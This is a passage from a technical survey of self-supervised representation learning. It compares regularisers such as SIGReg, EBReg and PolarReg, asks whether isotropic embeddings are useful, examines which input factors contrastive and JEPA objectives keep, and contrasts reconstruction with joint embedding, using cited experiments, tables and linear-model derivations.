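EBReg does not guarantee recovery from collapse. It amplifies a small existing variance under the assumptions of the proof, but its average push is zero in a direction with exactly zero variance. Repulsion in a linear contrastive network has the same limitation.

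The experiments report both probe accuracy on ImageNet and the effective rank of the representation.

| Network | Objective | Linear probe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 68.0% | 1,368 |
| ResNet-50 | SIGReg | 66.4% | 1,256 |
| ResNet-50 | EBReg | 67.9% | 1,431 |
| ViT-L | SIGReg | 75.3% | 648 |
| ViT-L | EBReg | 75.6% | 759 |
| ViT-H | Improved I-JEPA | 79.3% | 527 |
| ViT-H | Improved I-JEPA with EBReg | 79.4% | 957 |

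EBReg gave the highest effective rank on every network, but its effect on accuracy was small. Adding it to the improved I-JEPA raised the rank by more than 80% and accuracy by less than 0.1 points. It also needs careful tuning, because changing $\gamma$ from 0.34 to 0.25 or 0.5 on ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by about four points.

### Does SIGReg reach its target?

Das and Chaudhari tested whether SIGReg could detect missing dimensions. They took batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined them to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The statistical test accepted every batch as an isotropic Gaussian. When they confined the batches to 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90% of them.

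A random direction mixes all the coordinates, so the variance along it is usually close to the average, even if many dimensions are empty. If $r$ of $d$ dimensions share the variance equally and the average is 1, the variance along a random direction itself varies between directions, with a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

For $d=64$ and $r=48$, this is 0.010. Estimating a variance from 256 samples adds random error of a similar size, about $2/256 = 0.008$, which makes the missing dimensions hard to detect. Testing more directions doesn't help, because neither number depends on how many directions are tested. A larger batch makes the missing dimensions easier to detect, and with 1,024 embeddings the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

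Das and Chaudhari built these batches to pass the test, and ordinary training may not produce them. They also prove that SIGReg is higher on average for Gaussian embeddings with missing dimensions than for isotropic ones. Minimizing it therefore favors embeddings that use all their dimensions, but perhaps too weakly to overcome the alignment term. Throughout training in their LeJEPA runs, the effective number of dimensions stayed well below the number available.

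They also object to the Gaussian target itself. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of image $i$ have embeddings of length $\rho_i$, the image's alignment loss is proportional to $\rho_i^2 D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of its views differ. Training can lower the loss by giving shorter embeddings to images with large $D_i$, which are often ambiguous, and length then depends on direction.

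PolarReg, an alternative to SIGReg, sets the distributions of embedding lengths and of the angles between embeddings, but lets length depend on direction. On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. A preliminary version of PolarReg reached 80.0% with an added penalty for length depending on direction and 81.0% without it, and the final version reached 82.4%.

These results are not evidence for unequal variances, despite the paper's title. If the lengths and angles match PolarReg's targets, the embedding's average squared component along every direction is within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, or within 0.125 for 256 dimensions. PolarReg drops the requirement that length and direction be independent, but it pushes the variances toward near equality more effectively than SIGReg does.

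Embedding length may also help detect unfamiliar images. Das and Chaudhari used short embeddings as a sign that an image was unlike the ImageNet photographs. Galaxy images, chest X-rays and retina scans each had between an 80% and 95% chance of having a shorter embedding than an ImageNet photograph. The method missed mild blur and contrast changes because augmentation had made the encoder invariant to them.

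### All dimensions in use, but little information

An embedding can use every dimension and still contain very little information about the input. Suppose inputs differ only in a standard normal variable $t$, and the network computes the embedding $\big(t,\ (t^2-1)/\sqrt2\big)$. Both coordinates have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, so the embedding satisfies the covariance conditions of W-MSE, Barlow Twins and VICReg. But the second coordinate adds no information, because it is a function of the first. SIGReg would penalise this embedding because the second coordinate isn't Gaussian, but it would not penalise a Gaussian embedding that encoded ten properties of shape and nothing about colour.

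Imposing the condition on the embedding also does not impose it on the representation. The optimality arguments concern the vectors that a probe receives, but LeJEPA and competing methods usually apply the loss to the output of a projector. In Balestriero and LeCun's tests of projector size, accuracy was highest with 64 embedding dimensions, far fewer than the representation has. In Kappiyath and colleagues' experiments, the effective ranks under SIGReg were also well below the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 representation and the usual 1,024 of a ViT-L.

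Forcing variances to be equal can do harm if some directions hold only noise. Suppose features have 10 informative directions with variance 1 and 90 noise directions with variance 0.0001. Noise then accounts for about 0.1% of the average squared distance between inputs. After whitening, it accounts for 90%, and a nearest-neighbour search becomes mostly random. During training, the alignment term discourages amplifying noise that differs between views, because this would push the views' features apart. It does not discourage amplifying irrelevant variation that both views share.

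The target can also lie between collapse and full whitening. *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes power-law spectra, the kind that α-ReQ measures, as covering this range. The degree of whitening affected accuracy most when labels were scarce, and adjusting the power-law exponent after pretraining improved results for several methods.

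### Is unequal variance useful?

Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, studied networks that predict the results of an agent's actions. A planner chooses the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal in feature space. If a linear encoder makes the features of states with covariance $\Sigma$ isotropic, the squared distance between a state $x$ and a goal $x_g$ is proportional to

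$$(x-x_g)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-x_g)$$

Suppose a robot's training positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre left to right and 0.1 metres front to back. An error of 0.1 metres front to back then counts as much as one of 1 metre left to right. If the goal is out of reach, the planner may choose the wrong compromise, even if its predictions are accurate.

Kang and colleagues let the variances be set during training, with a fixed total and a limit on their ratio. Planning improved in all four environments they tested, but letting the variances differ more did not always help. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) objects more generally that isotropy treats all directions as interchangeable, although data such as images and sequences have known structure.

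These objections depend on knowing something about the task or the data, whereas Balestriero and LeCun's argument is about tasks that nobody knows in advance. Their argument also has some experimental support. In *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), adding whitening raised nearest-neighbour accuracy, and for most methods the gains coincided with more equal variances.

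Equal variances are also easier to undo than collapse, because rescaling can shrink a direction that turns out to matter less but can't restore one with no variance. This favours isotropy for detectors, whose designers don't know which property will make an input unusual. The inverse-covariance weighting that misled the planner could help a detector, because it makes extreme values stand out in properties that seldom vary. But the features must contain those properties, which no condition on the shape of their distribution can ensure.

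## Which input factors do joint-embedding objectives keep?

The information the features keep depends largely on how the two views differ. Recolouring the views, as SimCLR does, rewards the encoder for dropping colour. An encoder can also lose a factor that both views share, even though the loss does not penalise keeping it. A designer can predict from the list of augmentations that the encoder will drop colour, but not which shared factors it will lose.

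### Factors that the augmentation changes

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an encoder keeps exactly the information that the augmentation leaves unchanged. The theorem assumes that a fixed function $f$ produces each image $x = f(c,s)$ from latent variables. The augmentation never changes the *content* variables $c$ but may change the *style* variables $s$, so the augmented view is $\tilde x = f(c,\tilde s)$. Colour therefore counts as style whenever the augmentation alters it, even if a later task depends on colour.

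The encoder $g$ has $n_c$ outputs between 0 and 1, one for each content variable, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $H$ is the entropy. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as the number of other inputs in each comparison grows. The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimises the objective satisfies $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The embedding then contains all of the content and none of the style.

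The proof begins with an encoder that achieves the best possible value of both terms by mapping the content to a uniform distribution over the available range. Every other minimiser must do equally well, so its two embeddings must match, which means that its output cannot depend on style. Its outputs must also be uniform, which prevents it from mapping different contents to the same output. With a single content variable, for example, a smooth function that took the same value twice would have to change direction in between, and its outputs would be concentrated around the turning point.

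The theorem allows content and style to depend on each other, but its other assumptions are strict. The image must determine all the latent variables, every combination of them must be possible, and each style variable must have some chance of changing over a continuous range. The result also assumes unlimited data, training that reaches the global minimum, and an encoder with as many outputs as there are content variables. In tests with too few outputs, the encoder kept only part of the content, in mixed form. With too many, it used the extra outputs for style, because this raised the entropy of the features.

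Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content and five style variables. Regressions on the embedding recovered the content almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. For style, $R^2$ was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when the style depended on the content. The 0.80 could mislead someone building a detector. A regression can guess the style from an embedding that encodes only content wherever the two usually go together, but such an embedding cannot reveal an unusual style.

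They also rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, hues and rotations, and trained a ResNet-18 with eight outputs. The table gives accuracy for object class (chance is about 0.14) and $R^2$ for the other factors.

| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
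| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Colour distortion removed the hues, as the theorem predicts. But with small crops alone, the encoder kept only the background hue and lost even the class, which cropping does not change. When the experimenters made the views by changing the latent variables directly, the encoder always kept the class. They suggest that real augmentations break the theorem's assumptions by changing several factors together and adding kinds of variation that the original images lack.

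The class has been described as the only content left after crops and colour distortion, but the embedding still predicted the spotlight's position with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The eight outputs may have had room to also encode factors that the crops only partly disturbed.

Some tasks need the factors that augmentation removes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, 2020) trained the contrastive method MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes, then used a linear probe to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. Adding rotation to the augmentation lowered the probe's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%). Accuracy on the object classes fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%.

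In another run, they turned both views of an image by the same random angle. The views then shared their rotation, so keeping it would not have made them harder to match. The probe still reached only 45.5%. Sharing a factor between views does not ensure that the encoder keeps it if the encoder can tell images apart without it.

Their own method, LooC, requires the encoder to keep the factor. It trains several embeddings on top of one encoder, each sensitive to one augmentation. In the rotation embedding, views of a photograph at the same angle count as matches, and views at other angles count as different inputs. An encoder that ignored rotation could not separate the views at different angles. The probe's accuracy rose to 65.2%, and accuracy on the object classes was 80.2%.

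Keeping such factors also helped with fine-grained classification. When both methods used colour, rotation and texture augmentations, accuracy on 1,010 species was 41.7% with LooC features and 39.5% with MoCo features.

### When one shared factor hides another

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built images in which two shared factors compete. In one set of experiments, each image contained two handwritten digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels across experiments. The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified the 20-pixel digit after SimCLR pretraining at two temperatures or training with labels.

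| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

The probe identified the larger digit at least 97.7% of the time, but its accuracy on the small digit fell as the larger one grew. Cropping cannot explain this drop. It can remove the small digit from a view, so the views do not always share it, but the small digit's size never changed. The number of objects does not explain the drop either, because SimCLR did as well after pretraining on images with eight digits of equal size as after pretraining on images with one.

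In a second experiment, Chen, Luo and Li overlaid nine copies of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph. As they increased the number of different digit images, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the photographed objects. The overlaid digits had little effect on a network trained with ImageNet labels.

A third experiment added extra channels containing a random binary number, identical in both views. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features of the image itself. This happens because once the bits identify which two views come from the same image, learning other features can barely reduce the InfoNCE loss. In a batch of 1,024 images with 10 random bits each, an image shares its number with one other image on average. If an encoder used only the bits and separated different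 numbers perfectly, the loss would fall from 7.6 to about 0.9. For each extra bit, the batch would have to double to keep the same average number of images sharing a number.

The non-contrastive method BYOL had the same problem in preliminary tests. The bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

Encoders with a lower loss can represent some input factors worse. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that each combined one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse.

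Robinson and colleagues also proved that reaching the lowest possible loss does not determine which factors an encoder keeps. Suppose colour and shape are independent, and each varies evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. An encoder that outputs only colour matches the two views perfectly and spreads its embeddings evenly, and so does one that outputs only shape. Both therefore reach the minimum of InfoNCE in the limit of infinitely many comparisons.

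This does not contradict the theorem that all the content survives, because that theorem assumes the embedding has as many dimensions as the content. Here, colour and shape together need twice as many dimensions as the embedding has. A larger embedding might not solve the problem in practice. According to *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020), contrastive learning has many local minima that discard information about the input, even when the embedding is large. Training could stop at one of these even though a better solution exists.

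Robinson and colleagues suggest that contrastive networks favour simple features, as networks trained with labels do. In their images, a linear probe could predict colour well even from an untrained network's features. Their hypothesis fits the earlier analysis of slow growth, in which training can stall before directions with a weak initial signal have grown. But which factor is easy to learn depends on the images. *Addressing Feature Suppression* describes contrastive methods that learned the background object and ignored the digit, the opposite of what happened with the overlaid photographs.

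Lowering the temperature improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. A low temperature gives more weight to the inputs that the encoder separates least well, and if these have the same colour, only shape and texture can separate them. Robinson and colleagues proved an extreme version of this trade-off, in which every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses a factor if all the inputs in each comparison have the same value for it.

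Their remedy makes the comparison harder without holding any factor fixed. For embeddings of length 1, it subtracts a small amount $\epsilon$ from the similarity between partners and adds $\epsilon$ to every other similarity. This multiplies the weight of each wrong candidate, relative to the partner, by $e^{2\epsilon/\tau}$, which is about 2.7 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=0.2$. A factor that separates the images only narrowly is then no longer enough to distinguish the partner from the wrong candidates. Training on the average of this loss and ordinary InfoNCE improved the probes for colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, it raised the $R^2$ for predicting a measure of lung function from 0.566 to 0.615.

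### Conditions for recovering every factor

Under suitable assumptions about how the data arise, contrastive learning can recover the latent variables, as Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) argued in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved a result of this kind for LeJEPA, which combines alignment with a Gaussian target. They assume $n$ independent latent variables with a standard normal distribution, and views related by

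$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is independent standard normal noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. If the $n$-dimensional embedding has exactly a standard Gaussian distribution, the alignment loss is at least $2n(1-\rho)$. Only a rotation or reflection of the latent variables achieves this value, so a linear probe can recover all of them.

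The encoder keeps every latent variable, even though they all change between views and the earlier theorem would therefore count them as style. It has to use all $n$ output dimensions, and no features it could put there are more stable between views than the latent variables themselves. A linear function of them has correlation $\rho$ between views, while a polynomial component of degree $k$ has a correlation of only $\rho^k$. In the earlier embedding $\big(t,\ (t^2-1)/\sqrt2\big)$, the second coordinate is a function of the first. If $\rho = 0.9$, that coordinate adds $2(1-0.81)=0.38$ to the loss, whereas a second latent variable $u$ in its place would add only 0.2.

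This comparison assumes that all the latent variables are equally stable. If $t$ has a correlation of 0.95 between views and $u$ has a correlation of 0.8, the quadratic function of $t$ has a correlation of about 0.90, higher than that of $u$. If the loss constrains only the covariance, as VICReg's does, the encoder does better by encoding $t$ and its quadratic function and dropping $u$. A Gaussian target rules out this pair of coordinates, but only if training enforces the target closely.

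An experiment with images of a two-jointed robot arm shows a similar pattern. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian model, a linear probe recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.95 at high correlations. They then used pairs of frames from the arm's movements under a trained controller. For frames two steps apart, the first angle had a correlation of 0.999 and the second 0.996, but the probe's $R^2$ was 0.73 for the first and only 0.01 for the second. If the angles were Gaussian, a quadratic function of the first would have a correlation of 0.998, which is higher than the second angle's 0.996 and enough to displace it. At 16 steps apart, this advantage would disappear, and the $R^2$ for the second angle rose to 0.87. However, the movements broke several assumptions, so unequal stability may not be the only cause.

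When the assumptions held, both SIGReg and VICReg recovered 1,024 latent variables scrambled by an invertible network with an $R^2$ above 0.999, while InfoNCE reached 0.72. A small excess in the alignment loss allows a larger recovery error when the views are nearly identical ($\rho$ close to 1). If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$ and the covariance constraint holds exactly, the squared recovery error is at most $D + D^2$, where $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.06 at $\rho=0.9$ and 0.76 at $\rho=0.99$.

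Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among independent latent variables with additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. In reply, *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) points out that many real variables do not fit that description. A viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and the angles of two freely turning joints form a torus because each angle repeats after a full turn.

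They proved that latent variables spread evenly over a sphere can also be recovered, up to a rotation or reflection, if the embeddings have the same distribution. More generally, the embeddings' target distribution must match that of the latent variables, and no other function of those variables can be as stable between views as their coordinates. The table gives $R^2$ for recovering the coordinates with a linear probe.

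| Latent variables | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Direction on a sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The last figure is the average of the five successful runs out of ten; the other five averaged 0.597. Much of the drop in $R^2$ with a wrong target seems to come from the target having too few coordinates. The Gaussian target has two, while a direction has three and a pair of angles has four (a sine and a cosine for each). If a probe recovered exactly two coordinates, $R^2$ would be 0.67 for the direction and 0.50 for the angles, very close to the observed values.

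In a larger experiment, Nicollier and colleagues separated the effect of geometry from that of dimension. Their latent variables lay on a product of two spheres, a 128-dimensional surface in a 130-dimensional space. A 130-dimensional Gaussian target has enough coordinates, but it gave an $R^2$ of only 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the matching target. Nobody knows the number or geometry of the latent variables for photographs, so a designer cannot check whether the conditions for full recovery hold.

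### Inspecting trained features

Probes on real networks suggest that switching the task from matching augmented views to predicting hidden regions can change which factors the features keep. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, compared linear probes for the number of objects in rendered scenes and their distance. Their method, S-JEPA, adds a random variable to I-JEPA so that it can represent several plausible contents for a hidden region.

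| Network | Pretraining task | Count | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | Matching augmented views | 86.6% | 53.4% |
| iBOT, ViT-L | Matching augmented views, with masking | 85.7% | 62.8% |
| data2vec, ViT-L | Predicting hidden features | 72.7% | 53.0% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-L | Predicting hidden features | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| S-JEPA, ViT-L | Predicting hidden features | 89.4% | 73.8% |

DINO's low accuracy on distance may come from its training views, which include crops enlarged to a standard size. Enlarging a crop changes how near an object appears. But data2vec doesn't use such views and is no more accurate, so avoiding this augmentation does not guarantee that the features keep information about distance. The networks also differ in size and length of training.

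A probe can test only for factors that someone has labelled. RCDM, a method by Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, trains an image generator on frozen features so that people can look for other factors. They compare several images generated from the same feature vector with different random noise. A property that varies between the images is probably missing from the features, or the generator has not learned to use it. A property that stays constant may come from the features or from patterns the generator learned in training. If every banana in the training data is yellow, the generator can draw yellow bananas from features that contain no colour information. Giving it the features of a blue banana would distinguish the two cases.

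Giakoumoglou and colleagues adapted this method to S-JEPA's predictions of hidden regions. They kept the generator's noise fixed and varied S-JEPA's random variable instead, so every difference between the generated images came from the predictions. The images differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions such as sky or grass. These differences show which hidden details the visible part of an image does not determine, but they do not show everything the encoder keeps about the visible part.

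Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler decoder to show how strongly the training target affects what information the features keep. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, they trained a JEPA on images containing up to eight objects. Each action added or removed one object. The objects' shape and colour stayed the same throughout an episode, while their positions changed at every step. The network had to predict both the next embedding and a reward that depended only on whether the number of objects equalled a fixed value.

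The embeddings formed nine clusters, one for each number from zero to eight. A decoder that did not influence the encoder could not recover shape, colour or position. Shape and colour were the same in consecutive images, so the encoder could have kept them without making the next embedding harder to predict. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 random linear combinations of the image's pixels, the decoder could recover the positions and part of the shape and colour. Without any additional target, the embeddings collapsed completely.

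The features are most likely to keep a factor that no label depends on if it stays fairly stable between views, the training task cannot be solved nearly as well without it, and the embedding has room for it alongside the other factors. Factors that seldom vary in the training data are least likely to meet these conditions, because they do little to distinguish one training image from another.

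## How does what reconstruction keeps differ from what joint embedding keeps?

A reconstruction objective trains the encoder to reduce the error in the rebuilt image, not to match the embeddings of two views. Encoding the properties that change many pixels by large amounts reduces this error most. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that these properties are often of little use for recognising what an image shows.

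### High-variance directions come first

Balestriero and LeCun trained a classifier on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, after removing from every image either the directions in which pixel values vary most or those in which they vary least. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which account for 20% of it.

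The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%. The variance of natural images falls off quickly from one direction to the next, so the top set contains relatively few directions and the bottom set contains most of them. The experiment is good evidence that pixel variance is a poor guide to usefulness, but because the bottom set is so much larger, a single low-variance direction may still be less useful than a single high-variance one.

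Nonlinear autoencoders, unlike linear ones, can learn more than the top directions, but Balestriero and LeCun found that they learn the top directions first and the bottom ones much more slowly. This may be why the features of masked autoencoders keep improving even after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. How much the order matters depends on the images. For pictures without a background, the top fifth of the directions contained most of the information a linear classifier needed. For TinyImageNet, the share of that information grew only in proportion to the number of directions.

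The bottom directions contribute so little to the reconstruction error that it is a poor measure of whether the features contain them. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, one only to reconstruct and the other to both reconstruct and classify. Networks with the same reconstruction error had accuracies ranging from 50% to almost 90%. Similarly, features that reconstruct an image well may not represent a low-variance property that a detector relies on.

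### Why masking helps and Gaussian noise does not

Many reconstruction methods alter the input and make the network rebuild the original. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for a linear network, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does not change which directions the encoder keeps. If the data have variance $g$ in some direction and the noise has variance $s$, encoding that direction reduces the squared error by

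$$\frac{g^2}{g+s}$$

For any fixed $s$, this increases with $g$, so the directions stay in the same order however strong the noise is.

Masking can change which features reconstruction keeps first, because it affects isolated pixels differently from pixels that vary together. Suppose one pixel varies independently with variance 3, while four others always share a single value, which has variance 0.5. Together, the four form a direction with variance 2. Without masking, a linear autoencoder that stores one number keeps the lone pixel. If each pixel is hidden with a probability of 75%, the share that masked autoencoders usually hide, encoding the lone pixel helps only when it is visible and reduces the average error by 0.75. Encoding the group reduces the error by about 1.14, because any visible member provides the value of the others, so the autoencoder keeps the group instead.

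A real masked autoencoder usually counts the error only on the hidden patches. Encoding the lone pixel would then not reduce the error, because nothing visible predicts it when it is hidden. Ignoring such isolated details probably helps classification, since objects usually extend over many patches. In *How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022), a linear probe on a masked autoencoder reached 61.2% on ImageNet-100, but only 17.4% when the network trained without masking. Ignoring isolated details could hurt a detector, however. A scratch that fits inside one patch doesn't help predict the other patches, so training does little to make the encoder represent it.

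The best mask also depends on the data. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, masking made reconstruction more useful for classifying CIFAR-100, especially when the encoder had few dimensions, but on a set of Arabic digits, every mask larger than a single pixel made reconstruction less useful. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* proposes randomly varying how much of the input is masked during training, so the network has to capture features at several scales.

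### Ranking directions by size or by stability

Noise that is equal in every direction leaves the order unchanged, but most augmentations alter some properties far more than others. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out exactly what linear networks keep in that case. Their reconstruction objective is the average of

$$\|x - D\,E\,\tau(x)\|^2$$

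where $\tau(x)$ is a random view of $x$, $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is the decoder. Their joint-embedding objective is the average of

$$\|W\tau_1(x) - W\tau_2(x)\|^2$$

for an encoder $W$ whose features must have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.

Let $G$ be the covariance of the data, with mean zero, and $\Sigma$ the covariance that the augmentation adds. With room for $k$ numbers, the solutions depend on the $k$ largest singular values of these two matrices:

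$$G\,(G+\Sigma)^{-1/2} \quad\text{for reconstruction}, \qquad (G+\Sigma)^{-1/2}\,G\,(G+\Sigma)^{-1/2} \quad\text{for joint embedding}$$

If the data and the augmentation vary along the same axes, with variances $g$ and $s$, each objective gives every axis a simple score and keeps the axes with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{g}{\sqrt{g+s}}, \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{g}{g+s}$$

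The reconstruction score is the square root of the error reduction given above, and the joint-embedding score is the correlation between two views of the same input along that axis. Doubling both $g$ and $s$ multiplies the reconstruction score by $\sqrt2$ but leaves the joint-embedding score unchanged. Joint embedding therefore favours properties that are stable across views, even if they are small, whereas reconstruction favours large properties.

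Suppose the data contain one property that a classifier needs, the signal, and two others that it does not need. One of these two is strong, such as the brightness of the lighting, and the other is weak, such as a faint pattern that differs from camera to camera.

| Property | $g$ | $s$ | Reconstruction score | Joint-embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Strong nuisance | 25 | 10 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
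| Weak nuisance | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

If the encoder can keep only one number and the data contain only the signal and the strong nuisance, reconstruction keeps the nuisance and joint embedding keeps the signal. If the data contain only the signal and the weak nuisance, reconstruction keeps the signal and joint embedding keeps the nuisance. If all three are present, neither objective keeps the signal.

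A designer could suppress a nuisance by augmenting it more strongly. For joint embedding, the augmentation variance must exceed a tenth of the nuisance's own variance, because the signal's ratio of $s$ to $g$ is also a tenth. This threshold is 2.5 for the strong nuisance and 0.004 for the weak one. Reconstruction drops the weak nuisance without augmentation, but drops the strong one only if the augmentation variance exceeds 662, about 26 times the nuisance's own variance. The two objectives need equally strong augmentation when the nuisance and the signal have the same variance. Van Assel and colleagues prove a more general result for several signals and nuisances.

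More data does not remove the need for suitable augmentation. A linear model trained with labels learns to ignore irrelevant variation once it has seen enough examples, because that variation does not predict the label. Without labels, irrelevant variation looks like any other variation in the data. In an experiment that added 50 noisy dimensions to images of handwritten digits, reconstruction failed to filter out strong noise even with many images, unless the augmentation closely resembled the noise.

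Van Assel and colleagues suggest on their poster for the paper that this is why reconstruction works well for language. A word is already a compressed unit of meaning, so the parts of a text that vary most are mostly the meaningful ones. Pixels and sensor readings, however, contain a lot of variation that carries little meaning.

A decoder can undo any invertible linear change to the features, so the reconstruction solution determines which directions the features keep, but not how much each direction contributes to the distance between two inputs' features.

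### Pretraining on corrupted photographs

Van Assel and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave the same way by pretraining them with three methods on corrupted versions of ImageNet-100. Each image had the same corruption every time the network saw it, so the corruption was part of the data rather than the augmentation. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe of five corruption levels.

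| Corruption | Masked autoencoder | DINO | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.9% → 46.8% | 68.7% → 60.2% | 66.7% → 58.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 61.6% → 44.8% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 67.2% → 56.4% |
| Zoom blur | 64.1% → 51.3% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 70.1% → 63.8% |

The masked autoencoder lost the most accuracy under all three corruptions. Differences in augmentation might explain this, because each method used its default settings. DINO and BYOL normally blur some of their views, which trains them to ignore lost detail, while masked autoencoders normally train without blur. Architecture does not explain the gap between the masked autoencoder and DINO, since both used the same one. Pixelation and blur also fit the theory less well than noise does, because they remove information from the image instead of adding an independent nuisance.

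A similar doubt applies to a smaller example from Esser and colleagues, who drew points from two intersecting discs in three dimensions, one for each class, and reduced them to two features. VICReg almost separated the classes. Kernel PCA, which finds high-variance directions after a nonlinear transformation, did not, and adding unlabelled points did not help it. But only VICReg trained on augmented views, so the augmentation could account for part of its advantage.

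Van Assel and colleagues also varied the augmentation while keeping the method the same. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, VICReg's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 70.9% when the augmentation added more fog. Across 16 corruptions at five levels each, adding the matching corruption to the augmentation improved SimCLR in about two thirds of cases. This training probably makes detection harder, because the features of an encoder that has learned to ignore differences in fog may change little when the fog becomes thicker than any in the training data.

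### How a JEPA plays down noisy features

The joint-embedding formula assumes that the features have equal variance in every direction. Many JEPAs don't require this, and avoid complete collapse by blocking the gradient in one branch. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) analyses both this kind of JEPA and a masked autoencoder, using linear networks with $L$ encoder layers and a single-layer decoder.

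The input $x$ and the target $y$ are two related vectors, such as two views of an image. Each property has a covariance $\lambda$ between $x$ and $y$, and a regression coefficient $\rho$, which is $\lambda$ divided by the variance of the property in $x$. A low $\rho$ means that much of the variation in $x$ is noise unrelated to $y$. If both views have independent noise of variance $s$, then $\lambda = g$ and $\rho = g/(g+s)$, so $\rho$ equals the joint-embedding score.

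Let $w$ be the encoder's weight on one property. During training it changes according to

$$\text{JEPA: } \frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda\, w^{3-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\, w^3, \qquad \text{masked autoencoder: } \frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda\, w^{2-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\, w^3$$

The equations differ only in the exponent of the first term. A JEPA's growth term has an extra factor of $w$ because the target is itself an output of the encoder, so a property with a small weight also has a small target. Setting each rate to zero gives the final weights:

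$$\text{JEPA: } w = \rho^L, \qquad \text{masked autoencoder: } w = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$$

With one layer, a property with $\rho = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.5 in the JEPA and 0.71 in the autoencoder. With five layers, the weights are 0.03 and 0.56. Depth therefore makes the JEPA suppress noisy properties far more strongly, but affects the autoencoder much less.

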